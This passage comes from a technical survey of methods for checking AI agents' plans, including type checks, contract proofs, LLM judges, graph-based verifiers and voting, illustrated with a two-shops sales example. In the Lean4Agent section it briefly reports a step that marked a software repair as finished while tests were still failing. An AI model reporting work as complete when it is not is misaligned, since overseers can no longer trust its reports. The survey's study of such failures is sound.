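$$\mathrm{type}_{p_1}(\mathrm{Reads}(\ell)) \simeq \mathrm{type}_{p_2}(\mathrm{Reads}(\ell))$$

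where $\simeq$ means "is compatible with". In terms of the matching procedure, the checker copies its table at the fork, updates one copy along each branch, and at the join keeps only the artefacts that both copies contain in compatible forms.

Xu and colleagues describe a procedure in which, if a patient has a high risk score, the agent retrieves the patient's medical record and reports any chronic disease. The next step is to cross-check the patient's use of medical services, which may also require the record. The agent never retrieves the record for a low-risk patient, so a cross-check that needs it will fail. The workflow must either retrieve the record for all patients or change the cross-check so that it doesn't need the record.

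The two-shops plan could have the same fault. Suppose the agent has to save South's table if the audited accounts are out, and otherwise email the shop and continue. Step 4 then has no `south_sales` on the second path. If the agent instead saves a scanned page as `south_sales` on that path, the name is available on both paths but the forms are incompatible.

A checker that applies this rule literally can also reject a harmless plan. For example, a later step might read the medical record only when the risk score is high. The plan then appears to contain a path that skips the retrieval and still reads the record, although no patient's case could take that path. Moving the later step into the high-risk branch removes the false alarm.

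Parallel branches need different treatment because all of them run. Later steps should be able to use all their outputs, but only if the workflow passes them on. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four searches for papers run in parallel and a later step is supposed to merge the results. The workflow has no step that gathers the four lists, so the merging step cannot read them.

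ARTIC also uses declared inputs to restrict each step to the artefacts it declares. One patient qualified for complex care because their heart failure had recently worsened, but their doctor had requested chronic care. An agent with access to all the documents could rely on the doctor's request instead. In the compiled workflow, the step that decides on complex care receives only the risk score and the record of recent treatment.

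Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, including customer service and the handling of dangerous goods. Averaged over three models, agents resolved 84% of cases with the compiled workflows and 56% with the original text. On warehouse inspection, however, Qwen3-235B did worse with the compiled version, resolving 50% of cases compared with 80% with the text. It is unclear how much the join check contributed to the overall improvement, because the compiler also splits difficult steps and has language models review the result. The researchers measured the effect of removing several components, but did not test removing the static checks.

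### How much a type can say

Matching by name is the weakest form of the check. A type describes an artefact in more detail, and there are roughly four levels of detail:

- Name: an artefact called `south_sales` exists.
- Structure: it is a table with columns for the year and the sales.
- Permitted values: it has a row for each of the two years, sales are not negative, and the currency is euros or dollars.
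- Relations: the two rises that step 5 compares are in the same currency.

Each level catches faults that the ones above it in this list let through:

| Fault | Name | Structure | Permitted values | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 saves no table | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Step 2 saves a paragraph of text as `south_sales` | Passes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Step 1 gets only North's second year | Passes | Passes | Caught | Caught |
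| Step 3 omits the currency conversion | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Step 5 reads the two rises the wrong way round | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Without the conversion, step 5 compares 30,000 euros with 30,000 dollars. A check for plain numbers accepts both amounts, and both currencies are on the permitted list, so the checker finds the fault only if it compares the two units.

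To do this before execution, the checker needs types that contain variables. Let $u$ and $v$ stand for currencies:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{subtract} &: \mathrm{Money}(u),\ \mathrm{Money}(u) \to \mathrm{Money}(u)\\
\text{convert} &: \mathrm{Money}(u),\ \mathrm{Rate}(v/u) \to \mathrm{Money}(v)\\
\text{compare} &: \mathrm{Money}(u),\ \mathrm{Money}(u) \to \mathrm{Shop}
\end{aligned}$$

In the sound plan, subtracting North's figures gives euros, and the rate in dollars per euro converts them to dollars. Step 5 then compares dollars with dollars. In the faulty plan, "compare" requires $u$ to be both euros and dollars, so the checker rejects the plan. The checker can do this before execution only if the plan lists the currency of each shop's accounts. If the agent has to open the accounts to find out, the check has to wait until it does.

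A simpler rule requiring both rises to be in dollars would catch the same fault, but it would also reject a plan that correctly converts South's figures to euros. The relation allows either choice. Unit checks also catch a conversion in the wrong direction, since dividing euros by a rate in dollars per euro does not give dollars. They don't catch a wrong rate. If the agent uses 0.90 instead of 1.10, North's rise becomes 27,000 dollars, which has the right unit but makes South the winner.

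Language models can struggle even with the lower levels. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models produced structurally sound workflows for an IBM product, which required valid components, correct types and correct connections between variables. When the models wrote the whole workflow at once, their success rates ranged from 31.5% to 82.8%. A redesigned system that first declares the variables, then builds the main blocks and finally fills in the nested ones raised the range to 74.1–97.8%. The redesign also gave the models more reference material, so the split into stages may not explain the whole gain. Wrenn and colleagues stress that a structurally sound workflow can still use the wrong components or leave part of the job undone.

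### Coarse types in PlanCompiler

In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) tested how much a simple type system can do. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses operations from a fixed library of 25, such as reading a spreadsheet or filtering its rows, and specifies their settings and how they connect. There are only five types: file path, table, database handle (an open connection to a database), web response, and a wildcard that matches anything.

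A program then makes seven checks:

- every operation is in the library;
- every connection refers to operations in the plan;
- types match across each connection;
- there are no cycles;
- no operation is left unconnected;
- every operation after the first has exactly one input connection;
- all required settings are present.

If the plan passes, the program assembles ready-made code for each operation and runs it. The language model writes none of this code.

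PlanCompiler succeeded at 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote their own programs. A task counted as a success only if all three runs produced the right result. The whole benchmark cost $0.36 with PlanCompiler, $2.14 with GPT-4.1 and $18.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison favors PlanCompiler, because Harikumar designed the benchmark around the same library. Many tasks require an output column called `count`, the name that the library's counting operation always uses. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving that column another name. Counting these as successes would raise its total to about 246, still below PlanCompiler's 278. The test program also replaced malformed connections with a simple chain before running the checks, so the results provide little evidence of how well the checks detect such connections.

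PlanCompiler's 22 failures show what coarse types can and can't catch. In nine tasks, the planner confused a database handle with a file path or a table, and the type check rejected the plan before any code ran. In the other 13, the plan passed all seven checks and the code ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The planner had counted inside a database query, which named the column `COUNT(*)`. The checker treats a query only as a required setting and does not examine its text.

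A similar gap appeared during development, when plans that omitted the sorting operation's optional direction setting sometimes sorted the wrong way without an error. Harikumar made the setting compulsory, which forces the planner to choose a direction, but the checker still cannot detect a wrong choice.

PlanCompiler would reject the two-shops plan, although the plan is sound. Step 5 takes two rises as input, but the rules allow each operation only one input connection. The rules also allow a plan to use each operation only once, so the same operation could not read two sets of accounts. The high success rate therefore applies to straight chains, not to plans with branches or joins.

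### Relational types in ComfyTy

ComfyUI, a program in which people build image and video generators by connecting components, can accept incompatible connections because its built-in check compares labels. The check will not connect an image to an input for a latent, which is the compressed form of an image that a model works on. But the label does not include the family of models the latent belongs to. If a decoder made for the SDXL family receives a latent from the SD1.5 family, both the label and the number of channels match, so the run finishes, but the picture has the wrong colors.

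Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, looked for such incompatibilities in reports on ComfyUI's GitHub page. A language model classified the reports and found 753 cases, 31.5% of which caused no error message. The researchers then built ComfyTy, which adds the missing facts to the types. These facts include the model family, the dimensions and the kind of guiding image a component expects, such as an outline or depth map.

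Each component has a schema that relates its inputs to its outputs. A slightly simplified schema for the component that turns an image into a latent is

$$\mathrm{Image}(h, w, 3),\ \mathrm{VAE}(a) \to \mathrm{Latent}\!\left(\frac{h}{s(a)},\ \frac{w}{s(a)},\ c(a),\ a\right)$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the image's height and width, and $a$ is the architecture of the VAE, the model that does the compression. The architecture determines the scaling factor $s(a)$ and the number of channels $c(a)$. The latent carries $a$ with it, so a later component can require the same architecture.

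To check a workflow, ComfyTy gives each component a fresh copy of its schema and fills in the user's chosen settings. It turns each connection into an equation between the output's type and the input's type. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the equations. If there are none, ComfyTy rejects the workflow and names the components involved in the conflict.

Ma and colleagues prove that if ComfyTy accepts a workflow, no component with a schema will have the kinds of incompatibility that the types cover, including those that would produce a wrong picture without an error. The proof assumes that the schemas describe the components correctly and that anything unknown before the run, such as the size of an image the user loads, will satisfy the equations.

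Many components have no schema. ComfyTy treats their inputs and outputs as unknown and checks the rest of the workflow. A second theorem states that removing a schema never causes ComfyTy to reject a workflow it previously accepted, so missing schemas can hide faults but do not create false alarms.

ComfyTy was tested on 500 faults that had been introduced into official workflows and confirmed by running the results. ComfyUI's own check missed all 500, while ComfyTy caught 332, or 66.4%. It caught all 116 faults in which a latent or image came from another workflow, but only 16 of 52 faults in dimensions. Among 108 failures rebuilt from users' reports, it caught 64 of the 88 crashes and 8 of the 20 failures that gave no error. It accepted all 765 official workflows known to work.

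The low figure for silent failures is consistent with the theorem, because the researchers deliberately kept failures that ComfyTy's types cannot express and workflows containing components without schemas. But the figure does limit what a user can conclude when ComfyTy accepts a workflow, since the user may care about faults the theorem doesn't cover.

Checking took 5.46 milliseconds for the median workflow, and running the workflow typically took over 3,000 times as long. Checking is so fast that an agent could check every version of a plan it drafts. The reports also seem useful to people. In a study with ten participants, they helped raise the share of faults located from 35% to 87.5%.

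Writing the schemas takes the most work. When the researchers removed the schemas for half the component types, ComfyTy caught only 17.7% of 169 faulty workflows that it had caught with every schema in place. Detection falls this steeply because a conflict may depend on facts from several components, and losing any one of those facts can hide it.

In an agent's plan, a subagent that returns free text is like a component without a schema. If one carries out step 3, the currency of `north_rise` is unknown and the comparison passes. Requiring every subagent to return the unit with the number would restore the check.

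### Lean4Agent and what it assumes about the model

*Lean4Agent* combines artefact matching with contracts. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. One layer checks the structure of a workflow, including whether each variable has a source. The next layer checks the steps' contracts, which a language model writes from the workflow's instructions.

One of its examples is a workflow that answers questions about a research paper. The step `find_evidence` saves an artefact called `evidence_pack`, and the step `compose_answer` reads it. The two steps disagree about its contents:

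| | `find_evidence` writes | `compose_answer` reads |
|---|---|---|
| List of evidence | `snippets` | `passages` |
| Fields in each item | `text`, `source` | `quote`, `page` |
| Summary | none | `summary` |

A name check passes because `evidence_pack` exists. But Lean4Agent compares the structures and reports that no earlier step establishes the structure that `compose_answer` needs. Renaming the fields would not fix this, because no earlier step writes a summary or records page numbers.

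Agents also pass information through the conversation instead of a named artefact. In one workflow for repairing software, Wang and colleagues found that every step started with an empty conversation, although the instructions referred to earlier work. The step `verify_fix` was supposed to test a fix, but it didn't have the details of what an earlier step had changed. A checker can detect this problem only if the plan also specifies which parts of the conversation each step receives.

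All these checks say what should happen if each step does its job. Lean4Agent states this assumption as an axiom. Let $e$ be the values of all the variables before a step and $e'$ their values afterwards. For every step,

$$\mathrm{pre}(e) \Rightarrow \exists e'\ \mathrm{post}(e, e')$$

According to a comment in the code, this means the model does exactly what its instruction specifies whenever the precondition holds. The formula is much weaker, because it requires only that some values satisfying the postcondition exist, and it does not include the model. For example, if the postcondition of step 3 is that `north_rise` is an amount in dollars, a value of zero dollars is enough to make the formula true.

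The proof therefore shows only that the workflow could succeed, as in angelic planning. A guarantee about actual runs would require every result the model might produce to satisfy the postcondition, and no current model is that reliable. In one run, `verify_fix` treated a repair as finished although tests were still failing.

Another weakness of the axiom is that it applies even to a step with a contradictory postcondition, such as that `north_rise` is and is not in dollars. For that step, the axiom asserts that an impossible state exists, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. A checker should therefore test each postcondition for consistency before relying on it. The risk may be small in practice. When the researchers reviewed 1,460 conditions by hand, they found 36 mistakes, all of which made a condition too weak. Correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

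To test whether workflows that pass the check perform better, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a set of workflows for each of two benchmarks. They randomly picked three that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. On 50 difficult software repairs, workflows that passed solved 58.3% and those that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

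With three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the gap. The check also covers more than missing artefacts. Of 40 workflows for the questions about papers, 21 failed the check, but only 8 still failed when it left out rules about the workflow as a whole, such as judging all the answer options consistently.

Repairing a workflow gives better evidence because everything else stays the same. Letting the steps of the software workflow see the earlier conversation raised its success rate from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 (five more problems out of 50) and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5 (six more).

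### Faults that no type reveals

Artefacts can match at every level and still be wrong. If step 5 swaps North's rise and South's, it still compares two dollar amounts but names the wrong shop. Ma and colleagues exclude such cases from ComfyTy's scope because the connection is compatible but not what the user intended. Separate types for each shop's rise would prevent this particular mix-up.

Checking a table's name, columns, years and currency would not help if the table describes the wrong thing. Suppose step 2 should collect the South shop's figures but mistakenly collects those of South Harbour, another of the company's shops that reports in dollars. The table would pass all four checks. Adding the shop to the type helps only if the shop is identified from the accounts themselves, for instance by a shop number. If the agent fills it in, it will probably write "South". ComfyTy has the same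 problem with model files, whose family it can guess from the filename but identifies more reliably from data inside the file.

A step can also use a result computed from outdated data. Suppose North corrects its second-year sales from 230,000 to 225,000 euros after step 3 has run, and the agent repeats step 1. The new rise is 25,000 euros, or 27,500 dollars, so step 5 should name South. But `north_rise` still contains 33,000 dollars, so step 5 names North. To catch this, the checker has to record which version of `north_sales` each result came from and reject results based on an old one.

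False content is harder to detect. Even if the type records whether figures are audited, the agent may open a draft report by accident and mark the table as audited. Every check then passes, and the mistake can only be found by comparing the table with the accounts.

The instructions inside a step can be wrong too. In one version of the referral workflow, ARTIC wrote a step that checked only whether a referral message existed, although the original rules required the message to come from a qualifying source. The step read the right artefact, so matching could not reveal the error. A language model exposed it by working through an invented referral from an unqualified person under both the original rules and the compiled workflow.

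## Judging decompositions written in plain language

Most agents write their plans in ordinary sentences, with no methods, contracts or types to check them against, so a checker has to work from the wording. It can ask a language model about each split, compare the plan with a trusted one, or use a model trained on plans with known faults.

### Questions about each split

An LLM judge that only has to decide whether a plan looks good can overlook a gap in the middle of it. Narrower questions make this less likely. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use such questions for the related problem of estimating how likely it is that an agent succeeded, given the record of one finished run. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims until each can be compared with the record. If the task was to fix a bug,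 the smaller claims might be that the bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new ones.

The method assumes that a claim $G$ is equivalent to its sub-claims taken together:

$$G \equiv G_1 \wedge G_2 \wedge \dots \wedge G_m$$

King and colleagues check this with entailment tests. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

- Sufficiency: the sub-claims together entail $G$.
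- Necessity: $G$ entails each sub-claim.
- Non-redundancy: no sub-claim entails or contradicts another.
- Faithful restatement: if the model only rewords a claim to suit the task, the old and new versions entail each other.

These tests apply to claims about a finished run, and not all of them suit a plan. The sufficiency test can be used directly as the coverage condition. For the two-shops plan with the missing year, the judge would decide whether getting North's second year and both of South's years amounts to collecting both years for both shops.

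The necessity test needs different wording because a task can have several good decompositions. An agent could take both shops' figures from one combined, audited report, so completing "Collect the figures" does not entail completing step 1. A literal necessity test would therefore fail many sound plans. It is better to check whether the other subtasks would still complete the parent task without the one being judged, which is van Lamsweerde's minimality test. This would flag the needless staff count, which the non-redundancy test would miss because the count doesn't repeat another subtask.

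The restatement test can find lost restrictions. If a planner rewords "get South's audited sales" as "get South's sales", the first entails the second but not vice versa. None of the four tests checks the order of steps. Steps joined by "and" mean the same in any order, so a plan that names the winner before working out South's rise would pass all four. The judge needs a separate question about order.

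King and colleagues ran the tests on 300 graphs of claims that two models built for three benchmarks. Three models acted as judges. The table gives the average share of checks that a graph passed. The sufficiency scores are for software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), and the other scores are for office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym).

| Test | Model that built the graphs | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Qwen-3.8 27B | Judge: Gemini-3.6 Flash |
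|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Necessity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Faithful restatement | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Non-redundancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

All three judges rate GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs higher on the first three tests, but they disagree about how good the graphs are. Gemini passes twice as many of GPT-5.6 Sol's restatements as Qwen does. There are no human labels to check the scores against, so Qwen may be too strict or the others too lenient. The results of a rule such as "reject any split that scores below 0.7" would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

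The same paper also tested whether separate questions work better than one overall verdict. When Qwen gave a single confidence for the whole run, its average gap from the actual success rate was 0.38. Showing Qwen the finished graph of claims reduced the gap only to 0.35, while scoring each of the smallest claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10. But a plan judge mainly has to tell good plans from bad, and the separate scores were no better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. They reached 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the single verdict, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

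Multiplying scores also penalizes detail. In one office task that the agent completed, the smallest claims scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but the overall score was 0.58. A judge that multiplied its answers about a plan would likewise mark the plan down just for having many parts.

### Checking while the tree grows

Questions can also guide the planner while it builds the tree, so that it doesn't extend a bad split. *STEP Planner* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots. Whenever the planner adds a subtask, a language model receives the subtask, its parent task, the previous subtasks at the same level and a description of the robot. The model decides whether the subtask corresponds to a single action, and whether it fits the parent task, the robot's abilities and the surroundings. For example, picking up an object doesn't fit if the robot has only one arm and is already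 holding something.

If the subtask passes both checks, the robot carries it out. If it fits but is too large for one action, the planner splits it further. If it does not fit, the planner goes back and replans.

On 100 simulated household tasks, STEP Planner completed 40%, compared with 6% for the best of three other planners. The abstract's figure of 34% matches the difference between the two. Ordering errors were rare, at 2%, compared with 9% to 28% for the other planners. Additional or missing steps were still common, at 27%, compared with 32% to 36%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to the language model's limited understanding of its surroundings. The questions may also contribute, since they cover one subtask at a time and none is about whether the finished set completes the parent task. For example, both steps under "Collect the figures" would pass even if step 1 fetched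 only one year.

In *CAPER*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) have a model check the whole list of subtasks it wrote for a laboratory robot. The model checks for contradictions, repetitions and omissions, and then for impossible orders, such as heating a container before adding the chemical. It corrects any errors and repeats the checks until it finds none. This covers sufficiency and order, but a model that missed a step when writing the list may miss it again when checking.

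Removing the whole planning stage reduced success from 52.3% to 43.6% on mixing experiments and from 30.1% to 21.5% on growing crystals. It made almost no difference on picking up and placing an object. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues removed the self-check alone, so it is unknown how much of either system's success comes from its questions.

### Comparison with a reference plan

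A reference plan gives the checker a fixed standard. The checker first matches the steps of the new plan to those of the reference. If both plans use tools from a fixed list, it can match steps by tool name. If the steps are written in free text, it has to match them by meaning, as the LLM judge did in the web-agent study.

The checker can then measure how much the two plans overlap. If the new plan has $p$ steps, the reference has $r$, and $m$ of them match, the usual score is

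$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{p + r}$$

The score is 1 if every step matches, and each missing or extra step lowers it. The same formula works for the links between steps. A stricter measure, exact match, requires every step and link to match.

The sound two-shops plan, used here as the reference, has five steps and four links, since step 3 uses the result of step 1, step 4 uses that of step 2, and step 5 uses both rises. An agent that reads both shops' figures from a combined, audited report needs only four steps. Three of them match, for a score of 67%, and two of its four links match, for 50%. The plan also fails exact match, although nothing is wrong with it. Another agent might keep all five steps but leave the currency conversion out of the wording of step 3. If the checker matches steps by tool, that plan scores 100% on every measure, even though the agent reports a tie.

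Exact match can reject few valid alternatives when the tools leave little choice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, studied disaster-response plans that draw on 26 tools for jobs such as mapping floods. They examined 60 plans that had failed exact match. In 57, the planner had chosen a wrong tool or passed on the wrong information. The other three were correct but listed independent steps in a different order. A program that ignored the order of independent steps accepted those three and none of the 57.

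The reviewers saw a language model's labels before giving their own, which may have influenced them. An open-ended research question would also have many more good plans than a task with 26 specialised tools. For such questions, low overlap is a reason to check a plan more closely, not to reject it.

A reference also requires someone to have solved the task already. References are useful for testing planners on a benchmark, but a new user request does not come with one.

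### A verifier trained on plan graphs

A trained verifier needs reference plans only during training. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that language models miss faults in how steps connect because each step reads well on its own. Their example is a plan that produces a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other.

GNNVerifier uses a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it with information from neighbouring nodes. It does three rounds of updates, so its score for a step can reflect steps up to three links away. Each node is a tool call. Its numbers represent the meaning of the step's text and of the tool's description, the types the tool takes and produces, and how much better the tool suits the text than similar tools do.

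For each link from tool $u$ to tool $v$, the network receives three measures. The first is the share of $v$'s input types that $u$ can supply:

$$\mathrm{compat}(u,v) = \frac{|\mathrm{out}(u) \cap \mathrm{in}(v)|}{\max(|\mathrm{in}(v)|, 1)}$$

The second is how often $v$ directly follows $u$ in the training plans, and the third is how often other tools come between them. If a plan goes straight from one tool to another that normally comes two steps later, a step may be missing. The network also receives the user's request.

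Plans with their mistakes marked are scarce, so Hao and colleagues planted faults in correct plans in three ways:

- replacing a tool with another, usually a similar one;
- deleting one or more steps in a row and joining the ends;
- replacing two to four steps in a row with a single tool.

Each edit had to keep the types compatible, so a type checker would accept the result. Two to four faulty plans were made from each correct one, usually with one fault each. The network learned to give a correct plan a score of 1 and a faulty plan a score of $e^{-c/\tau}$, where $c$ measures the damage and $\tau$ controls how quickly the score falls. It also learned to estimate the risk that each node has the wrong tool and the risk that a step is missing at each link.

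If a plan scores too low, the system gives a language model up to three of the riskiest nodes and three of the riskiest links, with up to three suggested tools for each. The model may replace a tool or insert a step, with at most three edits in total. The system keeps the new plan only if the verifier scores it higher than the old one.

Suppose currency conversion is a separate tool call and the two-shops plan omits it. The verifier would rate the link from subtracting North's figures to comparing the rises as risky if the training plans usually converted amounts between those steps, and it could then suggest the conversion tool. It would be unlikely to flag the link if few training plans involved currencies.

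The table shows the percentage of plans that exactly matched the reference when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go. Each method could revise the plan once. The four datasets cover machine-learning tools, media editing, everyday services and a larger mixture of tools.

| Method | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| The model revises its own plan | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
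| LLM judge compares subtasks with the request | 34.0 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 26.5 |
| Program checks links, model corrects them | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

On DailyLife, both methods that rely on a language model alone did far worse than no check. The planner was already right on almost three quarters of the tasks, so the revisions could break many correct plans. GNNVerifier gained less when the planner itself used a graph network. On DailyLife, for example, it raised that planner's result only from 78.8% to 79.0%.

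Scoring nodes and links together seems essential. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that scored them largely separately, the results were sometimes worse than with no verifier. For the graph-based planner on HuggingFace, exact matches fell from 41.2% to 33.0%.

They also sorted the errors before and after repair into wrong tools, missing tools, links with incompatible types, links with compatible types that do not fit the request, and others. For plans written in one go, repair reduced errors broadly across the four datasets, especially wrong and missing tools. With ReAct, it most clearly reduced missing tools and links that did not fit the request. On DailyLife, ReAct's few wrong tools did not decrease, and its incompatible links rose from two to three. The graph-based planner had no incompatible links before repair, and repair reduced its missing tools and links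 that did not fit the request.

GNNVerifier's permitted edits don't let it delete the staff count or swap the poster and the chart back, although the swap is the paper's own example. None of the training faults removed a restriction from a step's text, so there is little reason to expect the verifier to detect a missing "audited". The score measures agreement with a reference, so some of the improvement may come from learning which of several good plans the benchmark uses as its reference.

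### Generating more candidates

A system can generate many plans and choose the best instead of repairing one. This helps only if the system can recognise a good plan, and Chen and colleagues measured how often it does. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, typically wrote 32 or 34 plans for each of 183 disaster-response tasks. A program removed plans with structural faults, and the system chose the most common remaining plan.

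With one plan per task, Qwen was right on 107 tasks. With four, voting selected a correct plan on at least 124. With all 34, the candidates included a correct plan for 159 tasks, but voting never selected one on more than 129. The first few extra candidates therefore helped, but voting mostly failed to select the correct plans that later ones added.

In each of the 11 sets of candidates, the vote missed an available correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks. The structural check never rejected a correct plan, so it did not cause these misses. But many wrong plans were structurally sound too. On one task, 22 plans assessed building damage when they should have mapped changes between images, and only two used the right tool.

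A more elaborate way of generating candidate plans, labelled tree search, also added little. With GPT-4o-mini, it found correct plans for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for independent attempts. Independent attempts using the tree search's prompt found correct plans for 154, so the prompt explains the gain. This method never used one complete plan to improve the next, so searches that do might still help.

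Chen and colleagues then gave a language model the tool specifications and asked it to choose among the three most popular plans. In 181 cases, the most popular plan was wrong but at least one of the other two was correct. The model picked a correct plan in 90 of these cases, while random choice would have done so in about 66. But in 175 other cases, the most popular plan was correct and the model chose a wrong one instead, for a net loss of 85 correct plans.

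The loss arose because there were many more correct choices to spoil than errors the model could have fixed. The vote had been right in 1,141 cases, and the model spoiled only about 15% of them while fixing half of the errors it could have fixed. The model also seemed to favor longer plans, since 53% of its harmful changes added steps, compared with 28% of its helpful ones. Allowing it to overrule only close votes removed most of the harm but gave no reliable gain.

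Generating more candidates is therefore worthwhile until the selector's choices stop improving, which happened here at between four and eight candidates. After that, a better selector would help more than additional candidates. For important tasks, a person could choose the plan, because when the vote missed a correct plan, that plan was among the three most popular 78% of the time.

### Measuring a judge with planted faults

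Planted faults can test a judge as well as train one. The tester collects plans that are known to be sound, introduces a fault into some of them, and counts how often the judge notices. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty, and the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Sound plans (80) | 16 | 64 |

Recall is the share of faulty plans that the judge rejects, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of rejected plans that are faulty, here 15 out of 31, or 48%. More than half of the rejected plans are therefore sound and would be sent back for unnecessary changes.

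Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor summary. This judge has an accuracy of 79%, but one that accepted every plan would reach 80% without finding any faults. Recall alone is just as misleading. A judge that rejected every plan, as the plan judge in the agent system VReAct did, would have perfect recall but a precision of only 20% on these plans.

Precision also changes with how often the planner makes mistakes. If $b$ is the share of plans that are faulty, $R$ the judge's recall, and $F$ the share of sound plans it rejects, then

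$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rb}{Rb + F(1-b)}$$

The judge in the example has $R = 0.75$ and $F = 0.20$. Its precision would be 79% if half of all plans were faulty, but 16% if only 5% were. The same judge can be useful with a weak planner and harmful with a strong one, so a tester should report $R$ and $F$ and calculate the precision for the planner in question.

Twenty faults are too few for a firm estimate. If the judge catches 15, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 53% to 89%. The tester also needs enough faults of each kind to report recall separately, because a judge might catch every unwritten table but miss every lost restriction. It helps to include the sound original of every faulty plan, because a judge that rejects both versions was probably not reacting to the fault.

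Someone has to confirm that each planted fault is really a fault. Deleting an unnecessary step does no harm, and a replacement tool might work just as well. Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. When GNNVerifier's training procedure replaces a tool, it leaves the step's text unchanged, so the text may describe one tool while the plan calls another. A planner that chose the wrong tool itself would probably write text that matched it. A fair test therefore needs step text rewritten to match the planted fault, as well as mistakes the planner made on its own.

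### When the judge shares the planner's blind spots

The planner's own mistakes matter most if the judge is the same model or a similar one. A model that fails to account for North reporting in euros will leave out the conversion when planning and fail to flag the omission when judging. A test with planted faults could hide this. Suppose the judge catches 75% of planted faults, but half of the planner's real faults come from misunderstandings that the judge shares. If it catches none of those and 75% of the rest, its recall on the planner's real faults is 37.5%.

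Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models repeat their mistakes. On 25 tasks, two separate runs of Qwen3.5-9B both voted for a wrong plan although a correct one was available. On 24 of those tasks, both runs chose the same wrong plan. The experiment tested planners rather than judges, but a judge built on the same model could well find that plan convincing.

Asking one judge repeatedly does not seem to help much either. King and colleagues had Qwen-3.8 27B decide ten times whether a run had succeeded and used the share of "true" answers as its confidence. On software repairs, this method was worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones than asking the model once for its confidence (0.54 compared with 0.66, where 0.5 is chance). On office workflows, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.60.

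Changing the prompt works for some models. Chen and colleagues found that a different prompt led to the same wrong winner on only 5 of 22 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, but on 14 of 15 with Qwen3.5-9B.

A judge from another model family is a more obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. In the entailment tests, Qwen was the strictest judge of its own splits, so it did not simply favor its own work. It could still have blind spots, because a strict judge can flag many harmless details and still miss a problem that depends on a fact it lacks. A direct test would give the planner's real mistakes to judges from the planner's family and from other families, and compare their recall.

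A second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the example with 100 plans, the first judge missed five faults. A second judge with the same recall but independent mistakes would catch about four of them, while one that made the same mistakes would catch none. However, with independent mistakes, rejecting a plan whenever either judge objects would also raise the number of sound plans rejected from 16 to about 29. Sending disagreements to a person avoids some of these needless revisions.

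A checker that works differently may complement an LLM judge better than another language model would. GNNVerifier learns from the structure of correct plans, and a program that matches inputs and outputs does not rely on a model to interpret the task. Neither would detect the missing "audited", so an LLM judge is still useful there. The best second checker catches the most faults that the first one misses, even if another has higher overall recall.

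## Checking a plan while it runs and after it fails

All checks before execution depend on assumptions about what the steps will find. Suppose North's audited accounts give sales in thousands of euros. Step 1 copies 200 and 230 into a column marked "euros", step 3 converts the rise of 30 into 33 dollars, and step 5 names South. The plan was coherent when the planner wrote it, but nobody could know which unit North used until step 1 opened the accounts. A test right after step 1 that rejected yearly sales below 10,000 euros would have stopped the run.

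The surroundings can also differ from what the planner expected. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated kitchen in which an agent has to cut an onion while a lettuce is on the cutting board. An agent using ReAct kept putting the onion on top of the lettuce and taking it off again. The recipe was correct, so no static check would have predicted this.

When an agent replans after a surprise, it creates subtasks that no static check has examined. If South's audited accounts are not out yet, the new step 2 might be to take the figures from the draft report, which lets the run continue but drops the user's restriction. The replacement therefore needs the same checks as the original, against the same parent task. The agent also has to decide which saved results still fit the new plan.

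### Tests that the planner writes in advance

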